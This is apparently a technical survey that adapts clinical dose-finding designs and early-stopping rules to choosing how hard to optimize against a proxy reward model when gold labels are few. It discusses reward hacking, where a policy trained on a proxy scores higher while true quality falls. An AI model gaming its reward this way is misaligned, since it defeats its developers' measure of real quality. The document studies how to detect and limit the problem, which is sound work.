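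Even the 16-patient example fails this test. The curve through the true rate of 3% at level 1 has b = 1.09 and puts level 3 at 17%, so it leads to level 3 rather than level 2. Cheung and Chappell proposed a weaker condition in 2002, and a later proof showed that it is sufficient. At any level that is too low, the curve through the true rate must lead to a higher level, and at any level that is too high, it must lead to a lower one. The 16-patient example meets this condition. A developer cannot check either condition in advance, because both depend on the true rates.

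EWOC also has a convergence theorem, but it covers a simpler model than the usual one. As Tighiouart and Rogatko present it, the theorem assumes that the event rate is known at both ends of the dose range, that the only unknown is one slope with a uniform prior, and that the true curve belongs to the assumed family.

No design can avoid such conditions entirely if it is also meant to give everyone the right dose. Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) proved in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies* that no design is certain to settle on the correct dose for every rising curve. The proof compares two curves that differ at a single level. Suppose the target is 30% and the rate at level 2 is 22% on both curves. Level 2 is correct if the rate at level 3 is 50%, but level 3 is correct if its rate is 32%.

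If the design works on the first curve, some finite sequence of labels must lead it to stay at level 2 forever. The same sequence has a nonzero probability on the second curve. If it occurs there, every later label comes from level 2, where the two curves are identical, so the data can't be used to detect the mistake and the search stays at the wrong level.

A design that always tests its current best estimate, as the reassessment method does, therefore cannot be consistent for every rising curve. Azriel and colleagues note that the argument also applies to parametric models with two or more unknowns, because labels at one dose cannot determine them all.

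Their remedy is to keep testing the two levels on either side of the target. They prove that this finds the right level for any rising curve, given enough labels. Doctors may object, because they would knowingly give some patients the second-best dose. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials* describes the same conflict in machine-learning terms, as a trade-off between the reward collected during a trial and the chance of naming the wrong dose at the end. A developer who scores responses offline has no patients to treat, so the conflict largely disappears. Once two neighboring levels seem to lie on either side of the target, the developer can divide the remaining labels between them.

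*Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2010) suggests a less demanding standard, under which a design need only eventually choose a level whose event rate is within some distance δ of the target. That may be enough for a developer who would accept either 27% or 33%.

Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, drops the fixed curve but keeps EWOC's rule. The model adds up many small regression trees and assumes only that average toxicity never falls as the dose rises. In simulated trials of up to 45 patients, the tree models had the smallest average error on four of seven curves. These models use a continuous toxicity score, which could suit gold labels that grade responses on a scale. Lee's consistency proof requires the trial to keep testing every part of the dose range, but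 the paper's trial rule does not do this because it never lowers the dose.

### Accuracy with few labels

We can infer little from these theorems about a search with 50 labels. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2012) advises against expecting more than a 50% chance of finding the right dose with about 20 patients and six or more levels, whatever the design. It recommends at least five or six patients per level, which would mean at least 30 to 36 labels for the example ladder.

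Azriel and colleagues' simulations are roughly in line with this. On a steep six-level curve with targets of 20% and 30%, the reassessment method identified the right level in 42% and 51% of trials, respectively, after 20 patients, and in 59% and 65% after 50. The best design without a fitted curve reached 62% and 69%. On a much flatter curve, no design got above 35% with 50 patients, and the reassessment method did worst. The flat-curve results are less certain because the levels listed as correct in the paper do not match its own definition.

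Other evidence is more favorable. O'Quigley and Conaway cite comparisons in which the reassessment method was only slightly less accurate than an ideal design that investigators could not use in practice. *GUIP1* (Dinart, Fraisse and colleagues, 2020) cites work that found that BOIN and the reassessment method perform similarly, and that the better choice depends on what the investigators already know about the curve.

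An EWOC trial can leave much uncertainty about the highest tolerable dose. Tighiouart and Rogatko report on a trial of the cancer drug R115777, with doses between 60 and 600 milligrams per square meter and a target of one third. After 33 patients, the median estimate of the highest tolerable dose was 328, with a 95% interval from about 160 to 536, which is 70% of the dose range.

### When the curve outweighs the labels

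*Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials* (Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer, 2008) describes a trial that used the continual reassessment method. As Wheeler and colleagues recount it, the investigators had gone from 10 to 25 milligrams, skipping two planned doses, and both patients at 25 milligrams had dose-limiting toxicities. The model still recommended raising the dose to 40 milligrams for the next patients.

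A made-up example shows how a one-parameter curve can do this. Suppose a ladder has three levels with guessed event rates of 2%, 5% and 15%, and the target is 30%. The developer collects 16 clean labels at the first level, then two labels at the second, both of which are harm events. The exponent that best fits all 18 labels is 0.62, which gives estimated rates of 9%, 15% and 31%, so the method recommends the third level. The two harm events raise the whole curve, but the 16 clean labels keep it low, and the curve cannot become steeper between the first and second levels.

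Neuenschwander and colleagues argue for a more realistic curve. A second parameter would let the slope change, so the two harm events could raise the estimate at the second level while the curve still fit the clean labels at the first. This is a strong reason to use two parameters early in a search, despite O'Quigley and Conaway's warning about what happens later. One can also run several sets of guesses side by side and give more weight to those that predict the labels better.

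The same problem could easily arise in a best-of-n search. Low levels take little compute to test and are usually safe, so a developer may have hundreds of clean labels at n = 1 before starting. In a one-parameter model, these labels would dominate the estimate at n = 256, where the proxy's errors may be quite different.

Simple limits on the model's recommendations also help. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* advises investigators never to skip a dose and to start no higher than the dose they expect to be right. In June 2012, the FDA rejected an EWOC design for the cancer drug OVI-117 and required accelerated titration instead. According to Rogatko and colleagues, the agency also wanted to prohibit escalation from any dose at which a third or more of patients had dose-limiting toxicities, "even if the model recommends it". In the worked example,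 this rule would have kept the continual reassessment method at level 3.

Rogatko, one of EWOC's inventors, and colleagues responded with simulations in which EWOC usually estimated the limit more accurately than accelerated titration and gave more patients a dose near it. The main comparison simulated outcomes from a curve of the kind EWOC fits, and further simulations used four other models to test the designs when EWOC's assumptions were wrong. Investigators can also leave the final decision to people. *Acute High Dose Melatonin for Encephalopathy of the Newborn (ACUMEN) Study* (Pang, Macneil and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of melatonin for newborns with brain injury in which EWOC estimates the risk at each dose. A safety board reviews the data after each group of three babies and recommends whether to raise, repeat or lower the dose.

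### Raising the bound during a search

A fixed bound of 0.25 keeps the search cautious even after the developer has learned a good deal about the limit. It also makes the final dose hard to choose. Wheeler and colleagues found that recommending the median estimate tended to set the dose too high, while recommending the next dose EWOC would have given tended to set it too low. Many investigators therefore start with a low bound and raise it gradually to 0.5, so that the final dose is the same as the median estimate. The R115777 trial, for example, started at 0.3.

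If the bound rises on a fixed schedule, the dose can go up right after a toxicity. Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, proved this and measured how small an increase in the bound is enough to cause it. A toxicity shifts the posterior distribution toward lower doses, but choosing a higher quantile can more than cancel the shift. In one simulated trial with a bound of 0.25, the eleventh patient had a toxicity at 336 milligrams per square meter. Raising the bound to 0.34 then would have increased the next dose. By the 24th patient, each new result moved the distribution less, so raising the bound by 0.05, to 0.30, was enough. Actual trials have used steps of this size.

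The same thing can happen on the example ladder. After the harm event at level 3, the probability that level 4 is too high is 45%. If the developer's schedule then raised the bound to 0.5, the search would move up to level 4.

Wheeler and colleagues proposed a bound that rises only after a clean result. After n patients, the next bound is

α = α₀ + (0.5 − α₀)(n − 1 − T)/S,

up to a maximum of 0.5. Here α₀ is the starting bound, T is the number of toxicities so far, and S is the number of clean results needed to reach 0.5. (The first patient does not count, because a toxicity there stops the trial.) For a trial of 40 patients with a target of one third, they set S to 12⅔, so that the bound reaches 0.5 about halfway through on average. If α₀ is 0.25, each clean result raises the bound by about 2 percentage points. A toxicity leaves the bound where it was, which guarantees coherence when doses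 are assigned one patient at a time.

In the paper's simulations, this version found the right dose about as often as versions with fixed schedules, and more often than a fixed bound in most scenarios. Under the fixed schedules, incoherent moves made up at most 0.42% of the increases in the bound, and even less when the trial had only six doses. The new bound matters mainly in a live trial, where using it has almost no downside.

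### Where a prior could come from

With 50 labels, the prior can noticeably affect the result, so the developer needs a reason for choosing it. The prior for the event rate at the lowest level is the easiest to justify, because the developer can label the reference policy's responses before the search and use those labels to set that prior in EWOC's two-parameter model.

Information about the limit is harder to find. Aouad and colleagues' rule for the divergence budget is so imprecise that it could justify a slight preference for some levels but not a confident prior. Without better information, a developer can give every level the same probability of being the limit. If the investigators doubt that the lowest level is the right one, O'Quigley and Conaway also suggest giving it a probability of 5% and each of the other five levels 19%. In the worked example, this lowers the probability that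 level 4 is too high only from 45% to 43%. For the reassessment method, software can supply the guessed rates. In Dinart and colleagues' example, the user chose level 3 as the likely limit for a 20% target, and the program filled in rates from 5% at level 1 to 53% at level 6.

Earlier runs on similar models are the most informative source, but also the riskiest if the proxy has changed. O'Quigley and Conaway describe how to add old results as *pseudo-data*, weighted less than new observations. Suppose an earlier run with a previous version of the reward model had 15 harm events in 50 labels at level 4. If these labels count in full, the probability that level 4 is too high in the worked example falls from 45% to 9%, and EWOC moves up. If each counts as a tenth of a label, the probability falls only to 40%, and EWOC stays at level 3. The smaller weight is easier to justify because a retrained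 reward model can fail in new ways.

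## Finding the peak when benefit rises and then falls

The designs so far are meant to find the highest level at which harm events are still rare enough, but that level may not be the best one. On the example ladder, best-of-64 just meets the 30% target, but average quality may already have peaked at best-of-16. Cancer researchers face the same problem with newer drugs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2022) explain that in chemotherapy, toxicity and efficacy generally both rise with the dose, so the highest tolerable dose is a sensible goal. In many immunotherapies, toxicity keeps rising after efficacy has levelled off, so a lower dose is better. Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Current issues in dose-finding designs*, consider it well established that conventional phase I designs cannot reliably identify doses that are both safe and effective.

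A developer can label one batch of responses and calculate the peak from it, or collect labels in stages and move toward the level that looks best. The first approach is simpler, but it needs far more labels.

### Calculating the peak from one batch

The HedgeTune algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues works as follows for best-of-n:

1. Sample responses from the reference policy, and get both a proxy score and a gold score for each.
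2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, so that the best response in the sample is near 1 and the worst is near 0.
3. Find the n at which a small increase in n no longer changes expected true reward.

Expected true reward is the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹, where r(u) is again the average true reward at percentile u. Differentiating with respect to n gives the condition for the third step:

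∫ r(u)(1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 10 this percentile is 0.90, so a slightly larger n moves probability from the bottom 90% of responses to the top 10%. At the peak, the gain from the top group exactly offsets the loss from the rest.

Suppose r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. True reward then rises with the percentile until about the 95th and falls to zero at the top. Expected true reward under best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), and its slope is zero when n + 100 = 10(n + 1), which gives n = 10. It is 0.49 at n = 1, 0.82 at n = 10, 0.59 at n = 64 and 0.28 at n = 256. The developer should also check that the slope is positive below the solution and negative above it, because the slope is also zero at a minimum.

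The algorithm can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which draws n responses and selects one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). Setting λ to zero makes all n responses equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed n, λ is best when true reward and proxy percentile have zero covariance among the selected responses. If the covariance is positive, a larger λ would still help.

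Khalaf and colleagues also introduce *best-of-Poisson*, in which the number of draws is one plus a Poisson random number. When the proxy scores are percentiles, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal KL-penalized policy's at the same average proxy reward. A developer could therefore estimate where the ideal policy peaks without training anything, but a real training run may not follow it.

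### The experiments behind HedgeTune

In the first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt. The researchers constructed a true reward that matched the proxy score except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy score rose. HedgeTune found the peak in true reward for all three selection methods. When the two rewards disagreed on only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward.

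The second experiment used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and a larger reward model as the gold standard. Each proxy and the gold model scored the same 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, which required about 10 million gold scores. Where true reward rose and then fell, the researchers found the best n, and soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak without the later decline. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best λ was zero, which gives the reference policy.

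The researchers say a main limitation is the need for true rewards, and suggest getting them from a language model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. They call this a one-time calibration, but a developer who retrains the proxy would have to repeat it. Neither experiment shows how well HedgeTune works with a few hundred labels.

### Why one batch runs out of labels at high n

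HedgeTune uses the same labeled responses to estimate true reward at every n. It gives each label the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹, so at high n nearly all the weight falls on a few top-ranked responses. A standard measure of how much information remains is the *effective number* of labels, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The weights average 1 and their squares average n²/(2n − 1), so M randomly chosen labels have an effective number of about

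M(2n − 1)/n².

With 256 labels, this gives the following values.

| n | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 256 |
| 4 | 112 |
| 16 | 31 |
| 64 | 8 |
| 256 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 |

The effective number of labels is also M divided by one plus the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n, so this divergence limits both Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee and the reuse of labels. At n = 64, a measured harm rate near 30% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. At n = 256, the selected response comes from the top 1/256 of the ranking 63% of the time, but a batch of 256 random labels contains on average one such response.

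A developer would need about 3,200 labels on randomly drawn responses to learn as much about n = 256 as from 25 labels on responses that best-of-256 selected. Selecting each of those 25 responses takes 256 draws, but generating and scoring text is usually much cheaper than expert labeling. The developer should therefore label responses selected at the higher levels of n, as a sequential design does.

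A developer can still reuse some labels by reweighting them. A label from best-of-m is worth m(2n − m)/n² of a new label for an estimate at a larger n. If n rises fourfold at each level, a label is worth 7/16 of a new one at the next level up and about an eighth of a new one two levels up. The same weighting fails for estimates at a smaller n, because best-of-64 almost never selects the middling responses that best-of-16 sometimes does. A developer who has labels from several levels can pool them, weighting each response according to how likely the whole set of levels was to select it.

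### Searching during a training run

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, searched for the peak while using reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. They used two proxy rewards. One measured how closely the model's words matched a human reply, and the other whether its reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The "true" reward was an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity.

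The researchers use *proxy point* to mean the value of a proxy reward at which true reward peaks. They first trained models on one proxy at a time and recorded where true reward started to fall. They then fitted a surface to the results from both proxies together. The joint peak differed from the two separate peaks because the proxies were correlated, so raising one also changed the other. A developer who combines several reward models therefore can't set a limit for each one separately.

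The researchers then trained a model to reach both proxy points and stay there while keeping its KL divergence as small as possible. The algorithm adjusted the weight on each proxy, raising it when the score was below its proxy point and lowering it when above. This method beat ordinary training with fixed weights. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long, because it aimed to hold the proxy rewards at fixed values instead of maximizing them. Setting the proxy points 10% too low or too high gave worse results.

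To avoid the ten preliminary runs needed to find the proxy points, the researchers tried searching within a single run using Nelder–Mead, a hill-climbing method. With two thresholds to set, the method keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle, and repeatedly replaces the worst pair with a new one, usually on the opposite side of the triangle. Each time, the researchers trained the model until it reached the new thresholds, then measured true reward. The search did well with 256,000 training steps, while the other methods needed ten runs of 128,000 steps before the final run. However, one search they show stopped at a local peak rather than the highest one. They also caution that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a good pair.

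The search would be harder with human labels. Suppose two settings differ by 0.1 standard deviations in true reward and each has 25 gold labels. The standard error of the measured difference is 0.28, so the worse setting looks better 36% of the time. A hill-climbing method that compares such measurements would often move in the wrong direction. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest Bayesian optimization as an alternative, which can account for noise by fitting a curve or surface to all the measurements.

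### Weighing benefit against harm

Clinical statisticians call the dose with the best balance of efficacy and toxicity the *optimal biological dose*. Finding it requires recording two outcomes for each patient, one for benefit and one for harm. A gold label can provide both if the labeler marks a response as excellent, unacceptable or neither.

*Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy–Toxicity Trade-Offs* (Thall and Cook, 2004) presents EffTox, a method that fits one curve to efficacy and another to toxicity. The logit of the toxicity rate is linear in the log of the dose, as in EWOC. The logit of the efficacy rate is quadratic, so efficacy can rise, level off or fall. For best-of-n, the dose would again be n.

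Doctors then describe three combinations of efficacy and toxicity that they consider equally good: the lowest efficacy they would accept with no toxicity, the highest toxicity they would accept with certain efficacy, and one in between. *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* describes the same procedure in planning a four-dose trial for multiple myeloma. A curve through the three points joins combinations that are equally desirable. To rate a dose, the design draws a line from its estimated rates to the ideal point, where every patient benefits and none has a toxicity. The score is

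desirability = (distance from curve to ideal) / (distance from dose to ideal) − 1,

with both distances measured along that line. If the curve is 0.6 from the ideal and the dose is 0.5 from it, the score is 0.2. A dose on the curve scores zero.

The next cohort receives the dose with the highest score among those that meet minimum standards for efficacy and safety, except that the lowest untried dose only has to meet the safety standard. The trial cannot skip an untried dose when moving up. An earlier design by Thall and a colleague applied both standards to every dose and often failed to reach higher doses that were safe and more effective. A best-of-n search could stall in the same way if the first few levels brought little improvement.

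Thall and Cook planned trials of up to 72 stroke patients and 36 transplant patients, so the method works at the scale of a small label budget. It takes a lot of preparation, though, because the prior matters when a model has six unknowns and data from only 36 patients. *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* describes repeated rounds of simulation and adjustment before the design behaved acceptably.

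*BOIN12* (2020) is simpler to run. It assigns a utility to each combination of efficacy and toxicity outcomes, and the investigators calculate a decision table before the trial. During the trial, they only have to look up the observed counts in the table, as with BOIN.

Another option is *unimodal regression*, which assumes only that benefit rises to one peak and then falls. For each possible peak, the developer smooths the observed rates so that they never fall before it and never rise after it, then keeps the version closest to the data. Suppose ten labels at each of six levels give benefit rates of 50%, 70%, 60%, 80%, 50% and 60%. The closest single-peaked curve is 50%, 65%, 65%, 80%, 55% and 55%, with its peak at level 4. The method will find a peak even when the true curve is flat, and with ten labels per level, these differences could easily be due to chance. The isotonic design in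 *Extensions of the mTPI and TEQR designs to include non-monotone efficacy* prevents some of the harm from choosing a wrong peak by first excluding unsafe doses. It then selects the remaining dose with the highest response rate, or the lowest such dose if several tie.

### A utility calculation on the ladder

*TODO*, a paper on comparing doses in randomized trials, defines utility as the efficacy rate minus ρ times the toxicity rate, where ρ is the harm of one toxicity relative to the benefit of one success. Here is the calculation for the example ladder, with made-up rates of excellent responses and ρ = 1.

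| Level | Excellent | Harm events | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (n = 1) | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| 2 (n = 4) | 22% | 8% | 14 |
| 3 (n = 16) | 36% | 15% | 21 |
| 4 (n = 64) | 44% | 30% | 14 |
| 5 (n = 256) | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| 6 (n = 1,024) | 34% | 60% | −26 |

Level 4 is the highest tolerable level and has the most excellent responses. But going from level 3 to level 4 adds 8 excellent responses and 15 harm events per hundred, so level 3 has the higher utility. Level 3 remains the best level for any ρ between 0.53 and 2, so the developer needs only a rough judgment of how bad a harm event is.

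The shortage of labels is a bigger problem. The developer would need about 970 labels at each of levels 3 and 4 to separate their utilities by two standard errors, whereas 60 at each would be enough to separate their harm rates, which differ by 15 points. With 25 labels at each, the utility at level 4 would look higher than at level 3 about 37% of the time. The peak is generally harder to find than the highest tolerable level, because a curve is flat near its peak, while the harm rate may be rising steeply where it crosses the target. With 50 to 300 labels, a developer can often find the highest tolerable level to within one step, but can seldom be confident which of two neighboring levels is the peak.

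A practical compromise is to use the harm rate to set a maximum optimization level and the utility to choose a level below it. If two tolerable levels have similar estimated utility, the lower one is safer, as it is when benefit plateaus.

### A bandit with a safety limit

A *bandit algorithm* chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, dividing its choices between uncertain options and the one that looks best. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, applied this idea to dose-finding. Their algorithm, SEEDA, gives one patient each dose and then repeats three steps:

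1. Fit a one-parameter toxicity curve of the kind used in the continual reassessment method.
2. Keep the doses whose toxicity could be within the target, allowing for error in the curve.
3. Among these, choose the dose with the highest sum of observed efficacy and √(c ln t / N), where t is the number of patients so far, N is the number who received that dose, and c is a constant.

The bonus in the third step is larger for doses that few patients have received, so a short run of bad luck does not rule out a dose.

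The safety guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true toxicity rate averaged over all patients exceeds the target by no more than a margin that depends on the shape of the toxicity curve. Because this is an average, a trial could meet a 30% target by giving half its patients a dose with a 10% rate and the other half a dose with a 50% rate. The researchers also prove that the expected number of patients on unsafe doses stays below a fixed bound however long the trial runs. That bound can exceed an entire label budget, because one of its terms is the number of unsafe doses divided by 2ε², where ε is a small constant in the proof. With two unsafe doses and ε = 0.1, this term alone is 100 patients.

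The second step is also less cautious than the paper's description suggests. The paper describes the remaining doses as safe with high confidence, but its formula shifts the curve toward lower toxicity before applying the target. The step is therefore unlikely to exclude safe doses, but it keeps unsafe ones until enough data accumulate.

A second version, SEEDA-Plateau, assumes that efficacy rises and then levels off. It often tests the dose that currently looks best and the doses on either side of it. In one simulation, efficacy reached its maximum at dose 3, while dose 4 was just as effective and slightly more toxic. SEEDA recommended each of these doses in about 47% of trials, while SEEDA-Plateau recommended dose 3 in 87%. The continual reassessment method usually chose dose 5, whose toxicity rate of 45% was closest to the 35% target, even though it was no more effective than dose 3. Each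 simulated trial had 900 patients in cohorts of three, and SEEDA-Plateau still gave about 16% of them one of the two unsafe doses. The results are therefore weak evidence about a search with 50 labels, but testing the levels next to the current best would also suit a curve that rises and then falls.

*Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants* (Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) objects that a trial cannot start by testing every dose, including the most toxic. Its algorithm, SAFE-T, starts with three patients at the lowest dose and goes up one dose at a time. It models toxicity and efficacy with *Gaussian processes*, which are flexible curves with uncertainty estimates. It allows a dose only if the estimated toxicity plus a margin for uncertainty is within the toxicity limit. In simulated trials of 51 patients, SAFE-T had the lowest or a comparable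 error in its final dose in 16 of 18 scenarios.

SAFE-T's safety theorem guarantees with high probability that every dose used is safe, which is stronger than a limit on the average. But it assumes that the true toxicity curve is drawn from the model's prior distribution and that certain approximations are accurate. SAFE-T's gradual start suits a live trial. For offline scoring, SEEDA's opening round is good enough and needs only one label per level.

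### Removing the fall instead of locating it

If a better selection rule stopped true reward from falling, a developer could choose a large n and skip the search. Several methods from 2026 try to prevent the fall through *pessimism*, which means discounting proxy scores that are likely to be wrong.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so its error can measure how unfamiliar a response is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy score and selects the response with the highest result. Training the network requires prompts and model-written responses but no gold labels.

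The researchers tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). They trained the small network only on GSM8K. Each table cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
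| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty made the fall much smaller on GSM8K but did not eliminate it. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the combined score still dropped by 7.5 points. On the two harder tests, ignoring the proxy worked better than combining it with the penalty, but a developer would need true labels to discover this.

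The strength of the penalty is also a new setting to choose. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% when the penalty made up 20% of the combined score and 81.0% when it made up 80%. Any share from 60% to 100% gave an accuracy of about 80% or 81%, so a rough choice would have been enough on GSM8K.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a simpler rule. The developer draws N responses and picks one at random from the top N/M. With N = 1,024 and M = 64, for example, the choice is among the best 16. However large N becomes, the rule makes a response at most about M times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Sriraman and Block prove a bound on how far the rule's win rate can fall below a better policy's, and this bound does not worsen as N grows.

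The true reward no longer falls as N grows, but it now peaks at some value of M and falls beyond it. In the earlier example, where r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, choosing from the top tenth gives a true reward of 0.85, slightly better than the best result for ordinary best-of-n. Choosing from the top 1/64 gives 0.49, and from the top 1/256 only 0.17, no matter how many responses the developer draws. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that M needs tuning. They also prove that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves close to the best possible guarantee for win rate, so they expect it to remain the usual method.

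The theorem does not help much in choosing M. Its bound on the shortfall in win rate includes a term equal to M times the rate at which the proxy and the true reward disagree about two random responses. Wang and colleagues' proxies disagreed with their gold standard on about 20% of comparisons. At that rate, the term reaches 1, the largest possible shortfall, at M = 5.

The right amount of pessimism depends on the proxy. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that when proxy scores are light-tailed, a very pessimistic rule wastes samples because it seldom picks the better ones. When scores are heavy-tailed, ordinary best-of-n is more likely to select responses whose extreme scores are badly wrong, so pessimism becomes essential. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reduces reward hacking by combining several reward models, but their weights need calibrating.

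These methods can greatly reduce the damage from a poor choice of n, and a developer with few labels could reasonably adopt one before starting a search. The developer would then search over whichever setting the method leaves open, such as M or the strength of the penalty. Either setting can form an ordered ladder, with M rising or the penalty falling at each level, but the developer would still need to check that harm events become more common along it.

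## Early-stopping rules and how they err

A developer can monitor one training run and stop it when some signal looks bad, instead of searching a ladder of levels. This needs no fitted curve, no prior and little planning. But with few gold labels, the signal is mostly noise, and the usual rules often stop runs that are still improving.

### The rules in use

| Rule | The run ends when | Gold labels during the run |
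|---|---|---|
| Divergence cap | KL divergence from the reference policy reaches a fixed value | none |
| Fixed share of training | a set fraction of the planned steps is complete | none |
| Loss plateau | the training loss has almost stopped falling | none |
| Successive falls | an evaluation score falls k times in a row | some at each checkpoint |
| Patience | the score fails to beat its previous best for k checkpoints | some at each checkpoint |
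| Best checkpoint | training is complete, and the developer keeps the saved version with the highest score | some at each checkpoint |
| Internal alarm | a measurement of a model's internal activations jumps | none |

The first three rules do not use true quality, so they work only if the developer already knows roughly where the decline begins. The proxy reward is no better as a signal of when to stop. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined, so a developer who waited for the score to level off would have kept training.

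Patience rules are common in ordinary machine learning. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) uses one as a baseline, returning the best checkpoint once held-out accuracy has failed to improve for two rounds. *LLMZero* (2026) instead uses a language model to check the training curves every 15 minutes and judge whether the run is still likely to beat the best completed one. This ended 62.1% of runs early and cut computing by an estimated 40–60%. The method helps a developer choose among many runs, but it can let a run continue past its peak if that run still looks likely to beat the others.

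### A test on simulated runs

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often several rules make mistakes by simulating a computing platform that runs many customers' training jobs, 80% of them RLHF. In 60% of the RLHF runs, which the paper calls "hacking" runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then dropped by 0.1 to 0.3. In the other 40%, the "healthy" runs, the underlying score rose until the end. The simulation evaluated each run after every 15% of training. The EvalStop rule ended a run after two successive falls in the evaluation score and kept the best checkpoint.

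In the table, precision is the share of stopped runs that were hacking, recall is the share of hacking runs that the rule stopped, and the last column is the share of other jobs that it stopped.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 50% or 65% of training | 57% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Loss plateau | 57% | 38% | 24.7% |
| Two successive falls | 98% | 99% | 1.5% |

The fixed-share rule stops every RLHF run, so its precision equals the share of those runs that were hacking. The loss-plateau rule has the same precision, so it did not distinguish hacking runs from the others. In the simulator, the loss levels off at about the same time in both kinds of run.

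The false-stop rates need a small correction. A rule that stops every RLHF run stops all the healthy ones, so its false-stop rate should be 100%, not 64.5%. The denominator for the lower figure appears to include other types of fine-tuning job, which the rule does not stop. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the two-fall rule's rate is about 2.3%, which is still very low.

Whether two falls is the right number to wait for depends on how often the developer evaluates. Stopping after one fall ended 127 jobs, after two 93, after three 57 and after four only 2, because few jobs have time for four falls after a late peak. Even with two falls, the rule stops jobs late, and EvalStop saved only 10% of the planned computing. It saved 24% with an evaluation after every 5% of training, and less than 1% with one after every 30%.

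All of these curves are synthetic. Zhang and colleagues based the hacking runs on Gao and colleagues' curves, and they say the main missing test is a replay on real training records. The most important simplification is that healthy RLHF runs always improve, whereas gold reward leveled off in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### The noise in gold labels

Zhang and colleagues also varied the random error in each evaluation score. The table converts their noise levels into numbers of labels, assuming that the score is the share of responses a labeler approves and that this share is near 50%. A standard error of σ then requires about 0.25/σ² labels.

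| Noise (σ) | Labels per checkpoint | Labels for six checkpoints | Precision | Recall | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 15,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 1,700 | 97% | 98% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 600 | 91% | 89% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 39 | 230 | 85% | 77% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 100 | 81% | 70% | 14.0% |

The paper treats noise of up to 0.05 as realistic. That is fair for a benchmark with hundreds of questions, but a developer who spreads 300 gold labels over six checkpoints has 50 at each, which gives a noise level of 0.07. With only 50 labels in total, the noise is about 0.17, which is beyond the range of the simulations. The researchers expect a threshold of two falls to be inadequate when noise exceeds 0.15.

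The precision in the last row also overstates how reliable the rule is, because 60% of the runs were hacking. With the same correction as before, the rule stops about 22% of healthy RLHF runs at that noise level. If only 20% of runs were hacking, fewer than half of the stopped runs would be hacking.

### False alarms on a plateau

Suppose true quality has levelled off and the scores differ only by independent noise. Three successive scores can come in six equally likely orders, and in one of them the score falls twice. Any three successive checkpoints therefore trigger the two-fall rule with probability 1/6.

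The rule is more likely to fire by mistake in a longer run. Ten scores can come in 3,628,800 orders, and only 822,041 of these avoid two successive falls, so the rule fires 77% of the time even when the scores differ only by chance.

| Checkpoints on a plateau | Chance of an alarm after two falls | Chance of an alarm after three falls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
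| 20 | 97% | 47% |

More labels hardly change these figures, because they bring the scores closer together but leave their order random. With very few labels, ties make alarms somewhat rarer. Evaluating more often saved the most computing in the simulations, but it also makes false alarms on a plateau more likely. Evaluating after every 5% of training gives 20 checkpoints and makes a false alarm almost certain.

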